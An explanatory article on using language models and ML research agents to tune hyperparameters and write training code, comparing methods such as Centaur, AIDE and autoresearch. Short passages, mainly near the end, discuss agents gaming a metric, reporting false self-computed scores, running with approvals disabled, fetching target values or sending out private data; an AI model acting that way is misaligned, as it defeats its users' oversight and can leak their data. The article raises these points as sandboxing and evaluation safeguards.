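Having many options seems important to the method. When the researchers gave TPE random subsets of the alternatives, results improved steadily as the subsets grew, and the full set did best. The winning combination was different for each of 18 regression datasets. The agent therefore gave TPE more ways to adapt the model to each table, rather than a single better recipe.

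Sergazinov and colleagues also tried an agent that edited the code separately for each dataset and kept every change that improved the validation score. On four datasets, with 50 trials each, this agent did 0.1% worse than classical tuning over the original space, while the enlarged space did 1.3% better. The editing agent cost $20–50 per dataset, whereas generating a search space cost about $10 per type of model, and that space can be reused on any number of datasets. Four datasets is a small sample, but the difference in cost alone would matter to a laboratory with hundreds of datasets.

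### Nine methods on one training script

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these designs on the same task. Each method had to improve the training of a language model with about 50 million parameters. The training script came from autoresearch, Andrej Karpathy's project in which an agent edits training code. Every run lasted five minutes on one H200 GPU. Each method had 24 hours of training time, and the researchers repeated the experiment with three random seeds.

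The score was validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the trained model needs to encode one byte of unseen text. For a text of B bytes divided into tokens t₁, t₂ and so on, it is

bpb = −(1/B) · Σᵢ log₂ p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

A lower score is better, since a model that predicts the text well needs fewer bits to encode it. Every method started from Karpathy's original settings, which scored about 0.991.

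The researchers extracted 14 hyperparameters from the script automatically and set their ranges by hand. The hyperparameters include the depth of the network, two batch sizes, four learning rates and the pattern of attention layers. Eight of the nine methods searched this space: random search, TPE, CMA-ES, SMAC, the hybrid Centaur, two versions of LLAMBO, and a language model that suggested settings directly. The ninth, free code editing, let a language model rewrite the whole training script. The main experiments used the open model Qwen3.5-27B, and the researchers repeated some with stronger models.

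| Method | Language model | Best bits per byte (mean ± standard deviation) | Out-of-memory failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 | 17% |
| Centaur | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9763 ± 0.0005 | 15% |
| TPE | None | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11% |
| Free code editing | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 5% |
| SMAC | None | 0.9778 ± 0.0020 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | None | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 16% |
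| Free code editing | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 | 12% |
| LLAMBO, as in the original paper | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9862 ± 0.0041 | 48% |
| Random search | None | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56% |
| LLAMBO, Optuna version | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9882 ± 0.0012 | 61% |
| Direct suggestion of settings | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 1% |

A run fails if the network and its batch of data don't fit in the GPU's memory. The program gave failed runs a score of 100 so that the optimisers would learn to avoid similar settings. TPE learned to avoid them, but LLAMBO failed almost as often as random search, even though the version based on the original paper showed the language model every failure. The Optuna version hid the failures and told the language model only whether each successful trial was among the best 20%.

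Ferreira and colleagues conclude that avoiding these failures matters more than trying diverse settings. But the time lost to failures can't explain much of the gap. A failed run took less than 30 seconds, so LLAMBO's roughly 240 failures used at most two of its 24 hours, and it still completed about 260 runs, compared with about 280 for TPE. The failures are more useful as a sign that LLAMBO wasn't learning from its results. A low failure rate doesn't guarantee success either. The language model that suggested settings directly almost never ran out of memory, but it stayed so close to the starting point that it hardly improved on it.

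### How Centaur works

Centaur adds a language model to a CMA-ES search. On every trial, CMA-ES draws a candidate configuration from its Gaussian. On about 30% of trials, chosen at random, the program shows the language model that candidate, the Gaussian's mean, step size and covariance matrix, the five best configurations and the last 20 trials. The language model can then accept the candidate or replace it. The program trains a model with the resulting configuration, and CMA-ES updates its Gaussian from the score.

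CMA-ES therefore also learns from trials it didn't propose. If the language model finds a good region, CMA-ES can move its mean there and sample later candidates from that region. In practice, Qwen3.5-27B replaced every candidate it was given, and a much smaller 0.8B version replaced 95%.

In one run, CMA-ES proposed batch sizes of 61 and 133,143, with attention over the full context in every layer. The language model changed the batch sizes to 64 and 131,072, powers of two that suit the hardware, and chose short-range attention, which uses less memory. It also raised one of the learning rates. The revised configuration got the best score in that run so far. CMA-ES has no built-in information about hardware or memory use and would have to discover their effects by trial and error.

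In the same run, the language model suggested 88 of the 275 trials and produced 6 of the 24 improvements, a success rate of about 7%, compared with nearly 10% for CMA-ES on its turns. The language model may still have helped indirectly by moving the Gaussian, but these counts alone don't show that its suggestions were better than those of CMA-ES.

Giving the language model more control made the results worse. With 80% of the turns, Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.9902, almost as bad as direct suggestion. The 0.8B model got its best score, 0.9744, with 10% of the turns.

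### How far the result can be trusted

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that language models work best as a complement to classical optimisers. Their evidence against LLAMBO and direct suggestion is fairly strong. LLAMBO trailed TPE by 0.0094, about 3.6 times the standard error of the difference, and led random search by only 0.0011, well within the noise.

The differences among the top methods are much less certain. TPE and free code editing with Opus 4.6 are 0.0002 apart, while the standard error is about 0.0019, so the experiment doesn't show which is better. The claim that a 0.8B model inside Centaur beats every classical method also rests on a lead of 0.0002 over TPE. Centaur with Opus 4.6 leads TPE by 0.0029, or about 2.2 standard errors, which is not significant at the usual 5% level with three runs each. The best of the three CMA-ES runs scored 0.9741, almost the same as Centaur's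 average with Opus.

It's also unclear how much the stronger language model contributed. The 0.8B model's score of 0.9744 came from two runs in which it had 10% of the turns, whereas Opus had 30%. The share of turns may matter as much as the choice of language model.

The 24-hour budget excludes the language models' response time. This favours Centaur over TPE, because Centaur made roughly 100 calls per run and TPE made none. It favours free code editing even more, because that method called the language model to write a complete script for every trial. Counting response time would strengthen the case for classical optimisers over both methods, though it would matter less if each training run took a day instead of five minutes.

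The researchers also report only the best validation scores, without a separate test score. These scores overstate performance, and the amount may differ between methods. The language models had no tools such as paper search or code analysis, and Qwen3.5 ran with its reasoning mode off. An agent that could inspect its failed runs might do better.

### Later tests

Studies since the spring of 2026 have used other tasks and, in some cases, newer models. Redko and colleagues gave CMA-ES, Centaur and three open language models 50 trials on each of several sets of mathematical problems. On problems based on physical systems, the language models alone beat Centaur in 33% of comparisons on average and CMA-ES in 40%. They also usually lost on a standard set of five-dimensional problems. But on random functions with many good solutions, they beat both methods about 80% of the time, because moving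 greedily toward a nearby solution was often enough.

Brunzema and colleagues obtained very different results for Centaur. They ran it and LLAMBO with Claude Opus 4.8, ten times each, on three neural-network tuning tasks from LCBench, a public benchmark. Both methods received a written description of the task. The table shows the median final regret, the gap between the best score a method found and the best known score. Sobol is an evenly spread form of random search, and Ax is a Bayesian optimiser from Meta.

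| Method | Airlines | Covertype | Dionis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sobol | 2.29 | 10.40 | 12.52 |
| Ax | 1.30 | 3.63 | 3.01 |
| LLAMBO | 1.21 | 3.38 | 4.95 |
| Centaur | 2.78 | 9.36 | 15.57 |
| Sara | 1.21 | 3.50 | 2.60 |

Centaur was worse than Sobol on two of the three tasks. LLAMBO, which had performed poorly in Ferreira and colleagues' experiment, beat Ax on two. Brunzema and colleagues suggest that Centaur adapts too late, because it begins with ordinary CMA-ES trials and then calls the language model only occasionally. A default starting point may also have helped Centaur in the earlier study. Brunzema and colleagues developed Sara, a competing method, so an independent comparison would be useful. Still, these results make it hard to recommend Centaur for general use.

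Sara supports combining the two kinds of optimiser, but it reverses their roles. The language model runs the search and uses a Bayesian optimiser as a tool. The model can get candidates from the optimiser, check how well the surrogate predicts, and narrow the search range before deciding what to try. To test whether the tool helped, the researchers hid the optimiser's predictions and suggestions but left the language model a command line. The version with the full optimiser did clearly better on random functions with 12 and 16 dimensions.

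Standard test functions gave a less reliable comparison because the language model, working without the optimiser, sometimes recognised a function and used prior knowledge of its shape. This happened even though the researchers had renamed the inputs and moved the optimum. LCBench is also public, so some of the language models' early success there could come from memory.

Two studies of other engineering problems suggest when language models are useful. In *VEHBench* (2026), which covers the design of devices that harvest energy from vibration, CMA-ES limited to six evaluations did worse than most frontier language models. But a fixed rule that used no evaluations scored higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro on one of the two reported measures. The default random forest similarly explained the adviser's early lead. *Better Together, in the Right Order* (2026) compares seven optimisers on 105 software-engineering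 datasets. The best classical method was in the top group on 71% of them, and the best method with a language model was on 75%, a difference too small to separate them clearly.

A language model seems most useful when each trial takes a lot of compute and the model's background knowledge fits the task. Its early advantage shrinks as the number of trials grows, because a classical optimiser has more results to learn from. For a few hundred short trials, TPE with a good starting point is probably the better choice. There is more reason to use a language model when the compute budget allows only ten long training runs, ideally in combination with a statistical surrogate.

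### What the loop fixes

In Centaur, every proposal has the same 14 fields, each with a permitted range. The language model may write anything in its reply, but the loop uses only the values in those fields. The evaluator and the budget are ordinary code outside the model's control. A bad proposal can waste a training run or crash it, but it can't change the validation data or extend the search. These limits apply however capable the language model is, so similar interfaces can serve as a safety measure.

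The program has to enforce the format for this to work. Rodrigues and colleagues tested a filter that rejects unknown model types, out-of-range values and values of the wrong type. They deliberately corrupted 40% of the proposals on three datasets. The filter reduced failed evaluations from 1.5 per run to none and cut wasted time by about a third, but it didn't improve the final accuracy, because the loop would never have selected the failed candidates.

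Free code editing keeps the same outer loop but removes most of these limits. The language model returns a complete Python script, which can open files, start other programs and use the network unless something outside the script prevents it. Ferreira and colleagues tell the model in the prompt that the script runs for exactly five minutes and that the data preparation file is read-only, but enforcing those rules requires file permissions, a separate timer and an isolated environment. A script that computes and reports its own score could also report a false one. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) raises the related concern that an agent working unattended may exploit loopholes in the metric instead of doing what its user intended.

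CAAFE and EvoPrompting also run code from a language model, even though they call the model at only one step of their loops. Calling it at one step doesn't limit what its code can do. A feature may take one line and an architecture a few dozen, but the program still has to require a restricted format or run the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment for untrusted code.

Agentic search spaces fall between these cases. The agent writes ordinary code, so Sergazinov and colleagues advise people to inspect it for bugs before using it. But the agent writes each module only once, and TPE can then choose only among the approved versions. In free code editing, the agent produces a new version of the script for every trial. The original autoresearch script has about 630 lines, and Opus 4.6 produced about 300 versions in 24 hours of training, so even a reviewer who read only the changes would have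 a new set to check about every five minutes.

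## Handing the job to an agent that writes the training code

Ferreira and colleagues limited most of their methods to 14 settings, with six attention patterns to choose from. With free code editing, a method could add a seventh pattern, remove attention or replace the optimiser. An ML agent has the same freedom, because each candidate it writes is a program that loads the data, trains a model and reports a score.

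Such a space is too large to list. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens, compared with 12,500 candidates in the earlier AutoML example. Almost none of these texts would run as programs, so random search would almost never find one that does. TPE and CMA-ES don't work here either, because they require every candidate to have the same fields. A language model makes the search practical because much of what it writes is working code, although this depends on the model. In Ferreira and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite failed to produce valid code in 87–94% of its free-editing trials.

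### AIDE's algorithm

Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *AIDE*, state the problem in one line:

s* = arg max h(s), over all s in S

S is the set of possible scripts, and h is the evaluator that scores each one. If performance is measured by an error, h is minus the error, so higher is still better. In the AutoML version of this formula, the tool chose an algorithm A and settings λ from lists. Here the script s contains both, along with the data preparation and everything else.

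AIDE stores its attempts in a solution tree. Each node is a script with its score, and each edge connects a script to a new version of it. The root, s₀, is an empty script. For a budget of N attempts, the algorithm is:

1. Start with an empty tree T₀ and use the empty script s₀ as the base s.
2. Ask the language model for a new script, sₙ = f(s, Σ(Tₙ₋₁)), based on s and a summary of the tree so far.
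3. Run the new script and record its score, vₙ = h(sₙ).
4. Add the script and its score to the tree as a node, with an edge from s.
5. Choose the next base, s = π(Tₙ).
6. Return to step 2 until n = N, then output the script with the highest score.

The search policy π is a short hard-coded rule. It starts new drafts until the tree has a set number of them. After that, it selects a failed script for repair, unless the program has already tried to fix that branch too many times. If there is nothing to repair, it selects the best working script for improvement. The open-source version debugs only with a set probability, so a bug that is hard to fix is less likely to use up the budget.

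The coding operator f has a separate prompt for each of these jobs. To draft, the language model writes a short plan and then a Python program that carries it out. To debug, it reads the error log and repairs the script without changing its approach. To improve, it makes exactly one "atomic" change, such as switching the optimiser. If it changed the features and the learning rate together, the new score wouldn't show which had helped.

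The summary Σ lists the ideas and scores of earlier attempts, with relevant settings and hints about errors. It leaves out the full logs to keep the prompt short. AIDE also puts a small data preview in each prompt, with facts such as the number of rows and the column names. For the materials table, the preview includes the name of the formula column but not a full analysis of the data.

h is less reliable in practice than in the formula. Each script normally makes its own validation split, so two scripts' scores may come from different rows. In *AIDE ML*, the open-source version of AIDE from its developer, Weco AI, a language model also serves as the evaluator and reads the score from each script's output.

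### Eight attempts at the bulk-modulus table

Suppose the materials scientist keeps her 1,500 test rows on another computer and gives AIDE the other 8,500, already split into training and validation rows. She asks for the lowest mean absolute error in gigapascals and allows three drafts and eight attempts in total. The scores in this table are made up.

| Attempt | Base | Operator | What the new script does | Validation error (GPa) |
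|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Empty script | Draft | Random forest on average properties of the atoms | 18.4 |
| 2 | Empty script | Draft | Boosted trees on a larger set of features from the formula | Crash |
| 3 | Empty script | Draft | Graph neural network on the crystal structure | 16.9 |
| 4 | Attempt 2 | Debug | Replaces the code that reads the formulas | 15.8 |
| 5 | Attempt 4 | Improve | Adds the volume per atom as a feature | 13.9 |
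| 6 | Attempt 5 | Improve | Trains on the logarithm of the modulus | 14.3 |
| 7 | Attempt 5 | Improve | Averages five models with different random seeds | 13.6 |
| 8 | Attempt 7 | Improve | Adds features from another library | Crash |

Attempt 2 crashes because its code can't read parentheses in formulas such as Mg(OH)₂. After the third draft, the policy selects this failed script for repair, and the repaired version becomes the best so far. Attempt 5 improves on it. Attempt 6 makes the error slightly worse, so attempt 7 goes back to the script from attempt 5 and tries a different change. Attempt 8 crashes because a library it needs isn't installed, and the budget runs out. AIDE returns the script from attempt 7.

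The gain of 0.3 gigapascals from attempt 5 to attempt 7 may be luck. The scientist will learn more when she runs the final script on her test rows. The trace also shows a weakness of the policy, which tries to improve only the current best script. It never returned to the graph neural network, because that script worked and was not the best, but a lower learning rate might have put the network ahead.

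### Agents that choose their own next step

AIDE's outer program decides which script to work on, and the language model only writes code. In a general coding agent, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, the language model makes both decisions. It runs a command, reads the result and chooses what to do next. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) describes such an agent as a policy

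π(cₜ | Hₜ₋₁)

where H is the history of all earlier experiments and c is the next configuration to try. The language model itself is now the policy π, which in AIDE was a few lines of ordinary code.

Jiang and colleagues built AIDE as an alternative to ReAct, an earlier agent design that adds every observation to the language model's context. They argue that this history eventually fills the context window. If each attempt adds 5,000 tokens of code and logs, 100 attempts take up 500,000 tokens, while 100-token summaries of them would take up only 10,000. They also argue that a language model works better on a small problem, such as fixing one script, than on a whole project at once. In the first tests on Kaggle competitions, general agents often stopped early or had trouble refining their work, whereas a loop like AIDE's continues until the budget runs out.

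But AIDE can learn about the data only by running a complete script and seeing how it performs. A general agent could test its formula reader on ten compounds before training anything, look at the rows with the largest errors, or return to the graph neural network because its loss was still falling. Jiang and colleagues report that AIDE did poorly on research-engineering tasks that involved a large codebase or needed several steps to make one improvement. On one of these tasks, it kept making small patches when it needed a new strategy.

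The case for a fixed tree search was stronger when language models lost track of long tasks. Agents can now work in a single session for up to 24 hours, as in the bare setup of Brilliantov and colleagues. A tree search is still easier to follow, because the user knows how many attempts it will make and by what rule, and AIDE saves a diagram of the tree with the code for every node.

### Autoresearch

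*autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026) reduces the idea to three files. The agent edits `train.py`, which contains a small language model, its optimiser and the training loop. It must not edit `prepare.py`, because that file loads the data and computes the score. The user writes `program.md`, a page of instructions in plain English. Each training run lasts five minutes, and the score is validation bits per byte. There is no other scaffold, so any general coding agent can do the work.

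The instructions take the place of AIDE's search policy. According to vibecodehq, the agent first runs the unmodified script to get a baseline and then makes one change per experiment. *karpathy/autoresearch*, a set of notes on the code, describes the rest of the loop. If the score improves, the agent saves the new version with git, a program that tracks changes to files, and if the score gets worse, it goes back to the previous version. After a crash, it tries a few repairs and then gives up on the idea. It must never stop to ask for human input.

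Karpathy let an agent work this way for two days. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran about 700 experiments and found 20 changes that improved training. Applied together to a larger model, the 20 changes cut training time by 11%.

nanochat's *Leaderboard* has the details. Nanochat is Karpathy's project for training language models cheaply, and its leaderboard records the time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on a set of 22 tests. The agent, running a private version of autoresearch, experimented on a model with 12 layers. Karpathy then used its changes in a model with 24 layers, and the time fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours on eight GPUs.

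The result doesn't seem to be due to luck. The previous version averaged 0.2571 over seven runs, three of which scored below GPT-2's 0.2565, while the new version averaged 0.2690 over five. The new version also had a slightly lower validation loss, even though it trained for less time. Karpathy made these measurements on his own project, but the code is public and other people can repeat them.

### How much of the new space agents use

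Critics told Karpathy that he had reinvented AutoML. He replied that older architecture searches were useless by comparison because his agent writes "arbitrary code", learns from its experiments and has access to the internet. He is right about the agent's abilities, but the critics have a point, because most of its changes were to hyperparameters such as learning rates, according to *karpathy/autoresearch*. Karpathy himself wrote on the discussion site Hacker News that, without more specific instructions, the agent seems to default to something like tuning. A classical optimiser may be faster for that kind of work. In Ferreira and colleagues' main experiment, classical methods found a configuration about as good as the code-editing agent's in roughly a quarter of the time.

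The agent made larger changes when Karpathy asked for them. For a second round, he told it to look for ideas in modded-nanogpt, a public project in which people compete to train a small language model quickly. The agent wrote new architecture code, some of which helped, and the time to match GPT-2 fell from 1.80 to 1.65 hours. No search over the original script's settings could have found these changes, but the agent drew on a project where people had already done much of the research.

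METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, found a similar pattern in the modded-nanogpt competition itself. Between May 2024 and March 2026, contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Four of the records are credited to an AI agent alongside a person. METR, which used Claude Code to help classify the records, rated the ideas behind these four as shallow or moderate and traced each to existing work. METR cautions that recent human records look much the same and that nobody knows how many failed attempts preceded the four successes. One agent did notice that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months.

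The AI company Prime Intellect tested originality more directly. It had Claude and Codex search for better optimisers, then added a rule that every idea must be new and not a recombination of published ones. It concluded that the agents could not meet this standard. This matters less to a materials scientist, who may only need an old method that nobody has applied to her data.

### The user's choices

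An agent will optimize whatever metric it gets, so that metric must stay comparable after any change the agent may make. Karpathy chose bits per byte because the loss per token depends on the size of the vocabulary. In the bulk-modulus example, a script that predicts the logarithm must convert its predictions back to gigapascals before computing the error. A metric with little noise is also better, because if repeated runs of the same script differ by more than a typical improvement, the agent will keep many changes that scored better only by chance.

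The scientist should herself write the code that splits the data and scores the predictions, and put it in a file the agent can't edit. If she needs predictions for new chemical systems, she should split both the validation and test rows by system. Otherwise the agent will spend the night improving predictions for systems that are already in the training data.

With five-minute runs, an agent can do about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight. A fixed time limit also lets the user compare a large, slow network fairly with a small, fast one. However, as with successive halving, the winner of the short runs may not be the best after a day. The autoresearch changes carried over from 12 layers to 24, but Karpathy had earlier tuned nanochat's batch size on a 12-layer model, and a 26-layer model worked better with twice that size. It makes sense to repeat the most promising changes at full length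 before relying on them.

The budget depends mostly on the cost of training. AIDE makes 20 attempts by default, and in Jiang and colleagues' tests the language model cost less than $1.50 per task for most Kaggle tasks at early-2024 prices. More attempts usually lead to a better score, but AIDE's scripts became more complicated as the search went on, which makes them harder to check.

A single search may also be unlucky. *AlphaLab* (2026) describes an agent system that trains small language models in runs of up to 20 minutes. Across five repeats of a 50-experiment search with the same inputs, the best scores ranged from 0.964 to 1.020 bits per byte, and the worst search did no better than a simple greedy loop. The scientist could divide her budget among two or three separate searches, although this experiment doesn't show whether that would beat one long search.

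The user also has to decide how often the agent must ask for approval. Karpathy tells people to "disable all permissions", by which he seems to mean turning off the approval requests. An agent that asks for approval overnight will do nothing until morning. But without approval requests or other limits, it can run any command its user could. According to the notes in *karpathy/autoresearch*, written instructions were enough to keep Karpathy's agent within the rules, but the file permissions and separate timer mentioned earlier are more reliable. Weco AI provides a command for running AIDE in a Docker container, a sandbox that can reach only the folders the user chooses.

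Autoresearch does not let the agent install packages, according to techntrek (2026). The ban makes results easier to reproduce and avoids running unknown code from the internet. It can also rule out good solutions that need a missing package, so it would help the scientist to install a library for crystal structures before she starts.

With internet access, the agent can learn from papers and code, as in Karpathy's second round. It could also download the values it is supposed to predict, since the moduli in Matbench are public. If the scientist's own measurements are unpublished, a script with internet access could send them elsewhere. She could instead download relevant papers and code in advance and block the connection for the training scripts. The prompts would still go to the company that runs the language model unless she uses a local model, which Weco AI expects to perform somewhat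 worse.

### What else the agent could train

AIDE's algorithm is not specific to materials or even to tabular data. The user states the goal in a sentence, and Weco AI's examples include predicting house prices, customer churn and the price of bitcoin. METR has used AIDE for AI research tasks it was not designed for, such as writing faster GPU code and fine-tuning GPT-2 to answer questions. AIDE beat all nine human experts on the GPU task.

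The materials scientist could likewise ask her agent to train a language model on a collection of papers, which AutoGluon's table predictor could not do. The agent's own language model already encodes knowledge of how transformers work, which optimisers suit them and how to fit a training run into a GPU's memory. The agent can also explain its choices, and its scripts record much of this knowledge in a form that people and other AI systems can read and reuse.

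Autoresearch applied the same kind of agent to language-model training. Kahn notes that the agent was improving a much smaller model, not itself. Karpathy expects every leading AI laboratory to use the method on larger models, though he admits that their code is far more complex than his 630 lines. An agent asked to predict bulk moduli may have the same skills, but its instructions, data, computing power and permissions limit it to that smaller job.

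## What makes an agent's search better

In the eight-attempt example, a different search policy might have returned to the graph neural network and found a better model. But the result also depends on the operators that write each script, what the agent retains from earlier attempts, and the language model. Developers usually change several of these at once, so only a few experiments show what each contributes.

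### Search policies and operators

Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, combined different sets of operators with three search policies. They tested the combinations on MLE-bench Lite, the 22 easier competitions in MLE-bench. They measured the medal rate, which is the share of competitions in which a submission would have earned at least a bronze medal.

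The first policy was greedy, like AIDE's. The second, Monte Carlo tree search, also gives neglected branches a chance. At each fork in the tree it follows the branch with the highest value of

Qᵢ + c · √(ln N / nᵢ)

where Qᵢ is the average reward from branch i, nᵢ is the number of visits to it, N is the number of visits to the fork, and c controls how much the search favours rarely visited branches. Suppose the boosted trees have an average reward of 0.8 after six visits and the graph neural network has 0.6 after one. With c = 0.5, the trees get 1.08 and the network gets 1.30, so the search goes back to the network. The third policy, evolutionary search, treats whole scripts much as EvoPrompting treats network architectures.

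With AIDE's original operators, neither alternative did better than the greedy policy. Toledo and colleagues then wrote new operators that adjusted how complex a solution the prompt asked for, showed the language model only the earlier attempts relevant to the job, and encouraged it to reason before writing code. Combining these operators with Monte Carlo tree search worked best, raising the medal rate from 39.6% to 47.7%, or about two more medals for every 22 competitions. So AIDE's operators had limited its performance, and choosing which script to edit more cleverly didn't help while the edits themselves were poor.

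Noise may have hidden some of the benefit of better policies. When scripts make their own validation splits and report their own scores, as AIDE's do, a lucky split can make a poor script look like the best one and mislead any policy. In *AIRA2*, a follow-up that shares many authors with the first study, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) fixed the splits in advance and hid the validation labels from the agents. They then removed one part of their system at a time. The table shows the average percentile that submissions would have reached on the human leaderboards of 30 competitions, with three runs per competition.

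| Version | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Full system, Gemini 3.0 Pro, 8 GPUs | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Operators limited to a single language-model call | 68.6 | 73.7 |
| No evolution, every attempt starts from nothing | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| Agents score their own scripts | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| One GPU | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| Full system, Gemini 3.1 Pro, 8 GPUs | 81.5 | 83.1 |

The standard errors range from 3.2 to 4.3 points, partly because some competitions are much harder than others. The 3-point loss from simpler operators could therefore be due to chance, but the 15-point loss from self-scoring is unlikely to be.

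In the full system, each operator is itself a small agent that can look at the data, run code and fix errors before it submits a script. Replacing each of these agents with a single model call lowered the score by 5.5 points after three hours but only 2.3 after 72. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that simple operators slow the search down but don't limit how good its results can eventually get, because later attempts can repair what one call gets wrong. A user with only one night would benefit more from better operators than a user with three days.

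*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six published agents on 18 research tasks, such as making a classifier fairer or more robust. Every agent used GPT-5.4, the same code editor and a budget of 100 experiments, and the researchers repeated each run three times. AI Scientist v2, which runs a tree search in four stages and keeps a journal of its findings, improved the test score by an average of 19.3% of the metric's full range. Karpathy's much simpler autoresearch reached 19.2%. AIRA, the Monte Carlo tree search agent from Toledo and colleagues' study, came last. Because the agents kept their own prompts and memory, AIRA's result can't be attributed to Monte Carlo tree search alone, but it shows that an elaborate search can do worse than a simple one.

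Autoresearch did best on tasks where small changes often helped and got stuck on tasks where they rarely did. Zou and colleagues used this to build an agent that starts with a greedy search and explores several branches once progress stalls. It beat all six other agents, although the team designed it after studying those agents' results on the same benchmark. Agents that improved early and kept moving in a consistent direction tended to finish with better scores. The variety of their solutions and the number of tokens they used were not significantly associated with their scores.

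### Memory across attempts

AIDE's memory is a short summary of its earlier attempts at the current task. ML-Master 2.0, which Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2026) describe in *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science*, keeps three kinds of memory and moves information between them. Given the table of bulk moduli, it would work like this:

1. The program turns a summary of the task into a vector and compares it with the vectors of earlier tasks. It retrieves lessons from the most similar ones, perhaps a set of hyperparameters that worked on another small table.
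2. The agent uses these lessons to write a first script and repairs it until it runs.
3. It writes a research plan with several directions, such as new features, a graph neural network and a better ensemble, and lists a few concrete experiments for each.
4. It carries out the directions in parallel. During this phase, the full code, error messages and scores stay in its working memory.
5. At the end of the phase, a language model condenses the logs into a few findings, for instance that volume per atom helps and that one of the feature libraries crashes. The findings replace the logs in the prompt.
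6. The agent writes a new plan using all its findings so far, and repeats the cycle until the time runs out.
7. After the task, the language model extracts lessons that might apply elsewhere and stores them for step 1 of a future task.

This design addresses the same problem of long histories that led Jiang and colleagues to give AIDE only summaries, but ML-Master 2.0 can still read every detail of the experiments it is working on. A poor summary could still mislead its later plans. If a graph neural network failed because of a bad learning rate, but the agent recorded that graph neural networks don't work, it might avoid them from then on.

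ML-Master 2.0 won medals in 56.4% of the 75 MLE-bench competitions, compared with about 29% for the first ML-Master. Zhu and colleagues credit the memory for the improvement, but the language model also changed. According to *MARS* (2026), the first version used DeepSeek-R1 for its leaderboard result, and the second used the newer DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

*MLEvolve* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shares information between branches of a search tree. When a branch goes several attempts without improving, the agent first reviews that branch's history. Later in the search, it can also show the language model the best scripts from other branches. If the best overall score stops improving, the agent starts a new branch that combines ideas from several old ones. It also stores the plan and outcome of each valid attempt and looks up similar records before planning the next. MLEvolve reached a medal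 rate of 65.3% in 12 hours, half the usual time. Among other designs, R&D-Agent pairs a researcher role with a developer role, and MLE-STAR starts from models it finds on the web and then refines selected parts of the code.

The "no evolution" row in the AIRA2 table is better evidence for memory than these medal rates, because the language model and hardware stayed the same. Without evolution, eight agents worked in parallel, and each started each new attempt with no memory of the last. They ended up at about the same level as a single agent that could build on earlier scripts. With evolution, the result after 72 hours was nearly 11 points higher. Evolution includes both shared results and the policy that chose which scripts to develop, so this difference measures the combined effect of memory and search policy.

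### Predicting a result before running it

An agent spends most of its time training models, many of which turn out to be useless. In *MLE-WORLD*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to predict what a script will print, so that an agent can reject some scripts without running them. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on records of 497,056 scripts that AIDE had run on 17 competitions. More than half of those scripts had crashed.

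The predictor, MLE-World, reads the script, a description of the data, the list of installed packages and the time limit. It first predicts the type of error, or "none", and then the printed output, the validation score and whether the script will produce a submission. The probability it gives to the error type serves as its confidence.

In one version of the search, the agent writes four candidate scripts and chooses among those that MLE-World expects to work. It picks the one with the highest value of

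v + βu

where v is the predicted gain over a reference score, as a fraction of that score, u is one minus the confidence, and β is 0.5. Suppose the reference error is 13.9 gigapascals. Script A has a predicted error of 13.5 and a confidence of 98%, so its value is 0.029 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.039. Script B has a predicted error of 13.8 and a confidence of 80%, which gives 0.007 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.107, and the agent picks B. This resembles the acquisition function in Bayesian optimisation, but u measures doubt about whether the script will run, which is only a rough guide to doubt about its score.

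Under a second rule, the agent runs the chosen script if the confidence is low or if the predicted score would be a new best. Otherwise it treats the predicted output as real and goes on to the next edit. The final submission always comes from a script the agent has run.

On 1,700 new scripts for the same competitions, MLE-World's predicted output matched the real output 77.9% of the time, compared with 41.1% for the best of the larger models that Ko and colleagues prompted for the same predictions. AIDE alone reached an average leaderboard percentile of 45.4. The best version with MLE-World, which revised each script several times using predicted output, reached 55.4 and cut the time spent running scripts from 9.9 to 5.7 hours per task. The time saving is clear, but the percentile gain is less certain because each task had only three runs and the average for AIDE alone has a standard error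 of 4.8.

MLE-World had also been trained on thousands of earlier scripts for every competition in this test, while AIDE had none to draw on. On three competitions left out of its training, MLE-World's accuracy fell to 53.3%, still above the 42.1% of the best larger model. A company that builds similar models every week may have the logs to train such a predictor, but the materials scientist with one table does not.

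### Training the language model to do the engineering

All these methods leave the agent's language model unchanged. Developers can also train the model on engineering tasks with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task and receives a reward for the result, and the training algorithm adjusts its weights to make successful actions more likely. This training can be slow because a machine-learning experiment can take hours, whereas a coding exercise returns a result in seconds, and a full competition attempt contains many experiments.

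Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AceGRPO*, avoid full attempts by training on single steps. Whenever the model writes a script, the program runs it and saves the resulting situation as a new exercise. A crash becomes a debugging exercise, and a working script becomes an exercise in improvement. The method builds on GRPO, a standard algorithm that has the model try the same exercise several times and compares each reward rᵢ with the group's mean μ and standard deviation σ:

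Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

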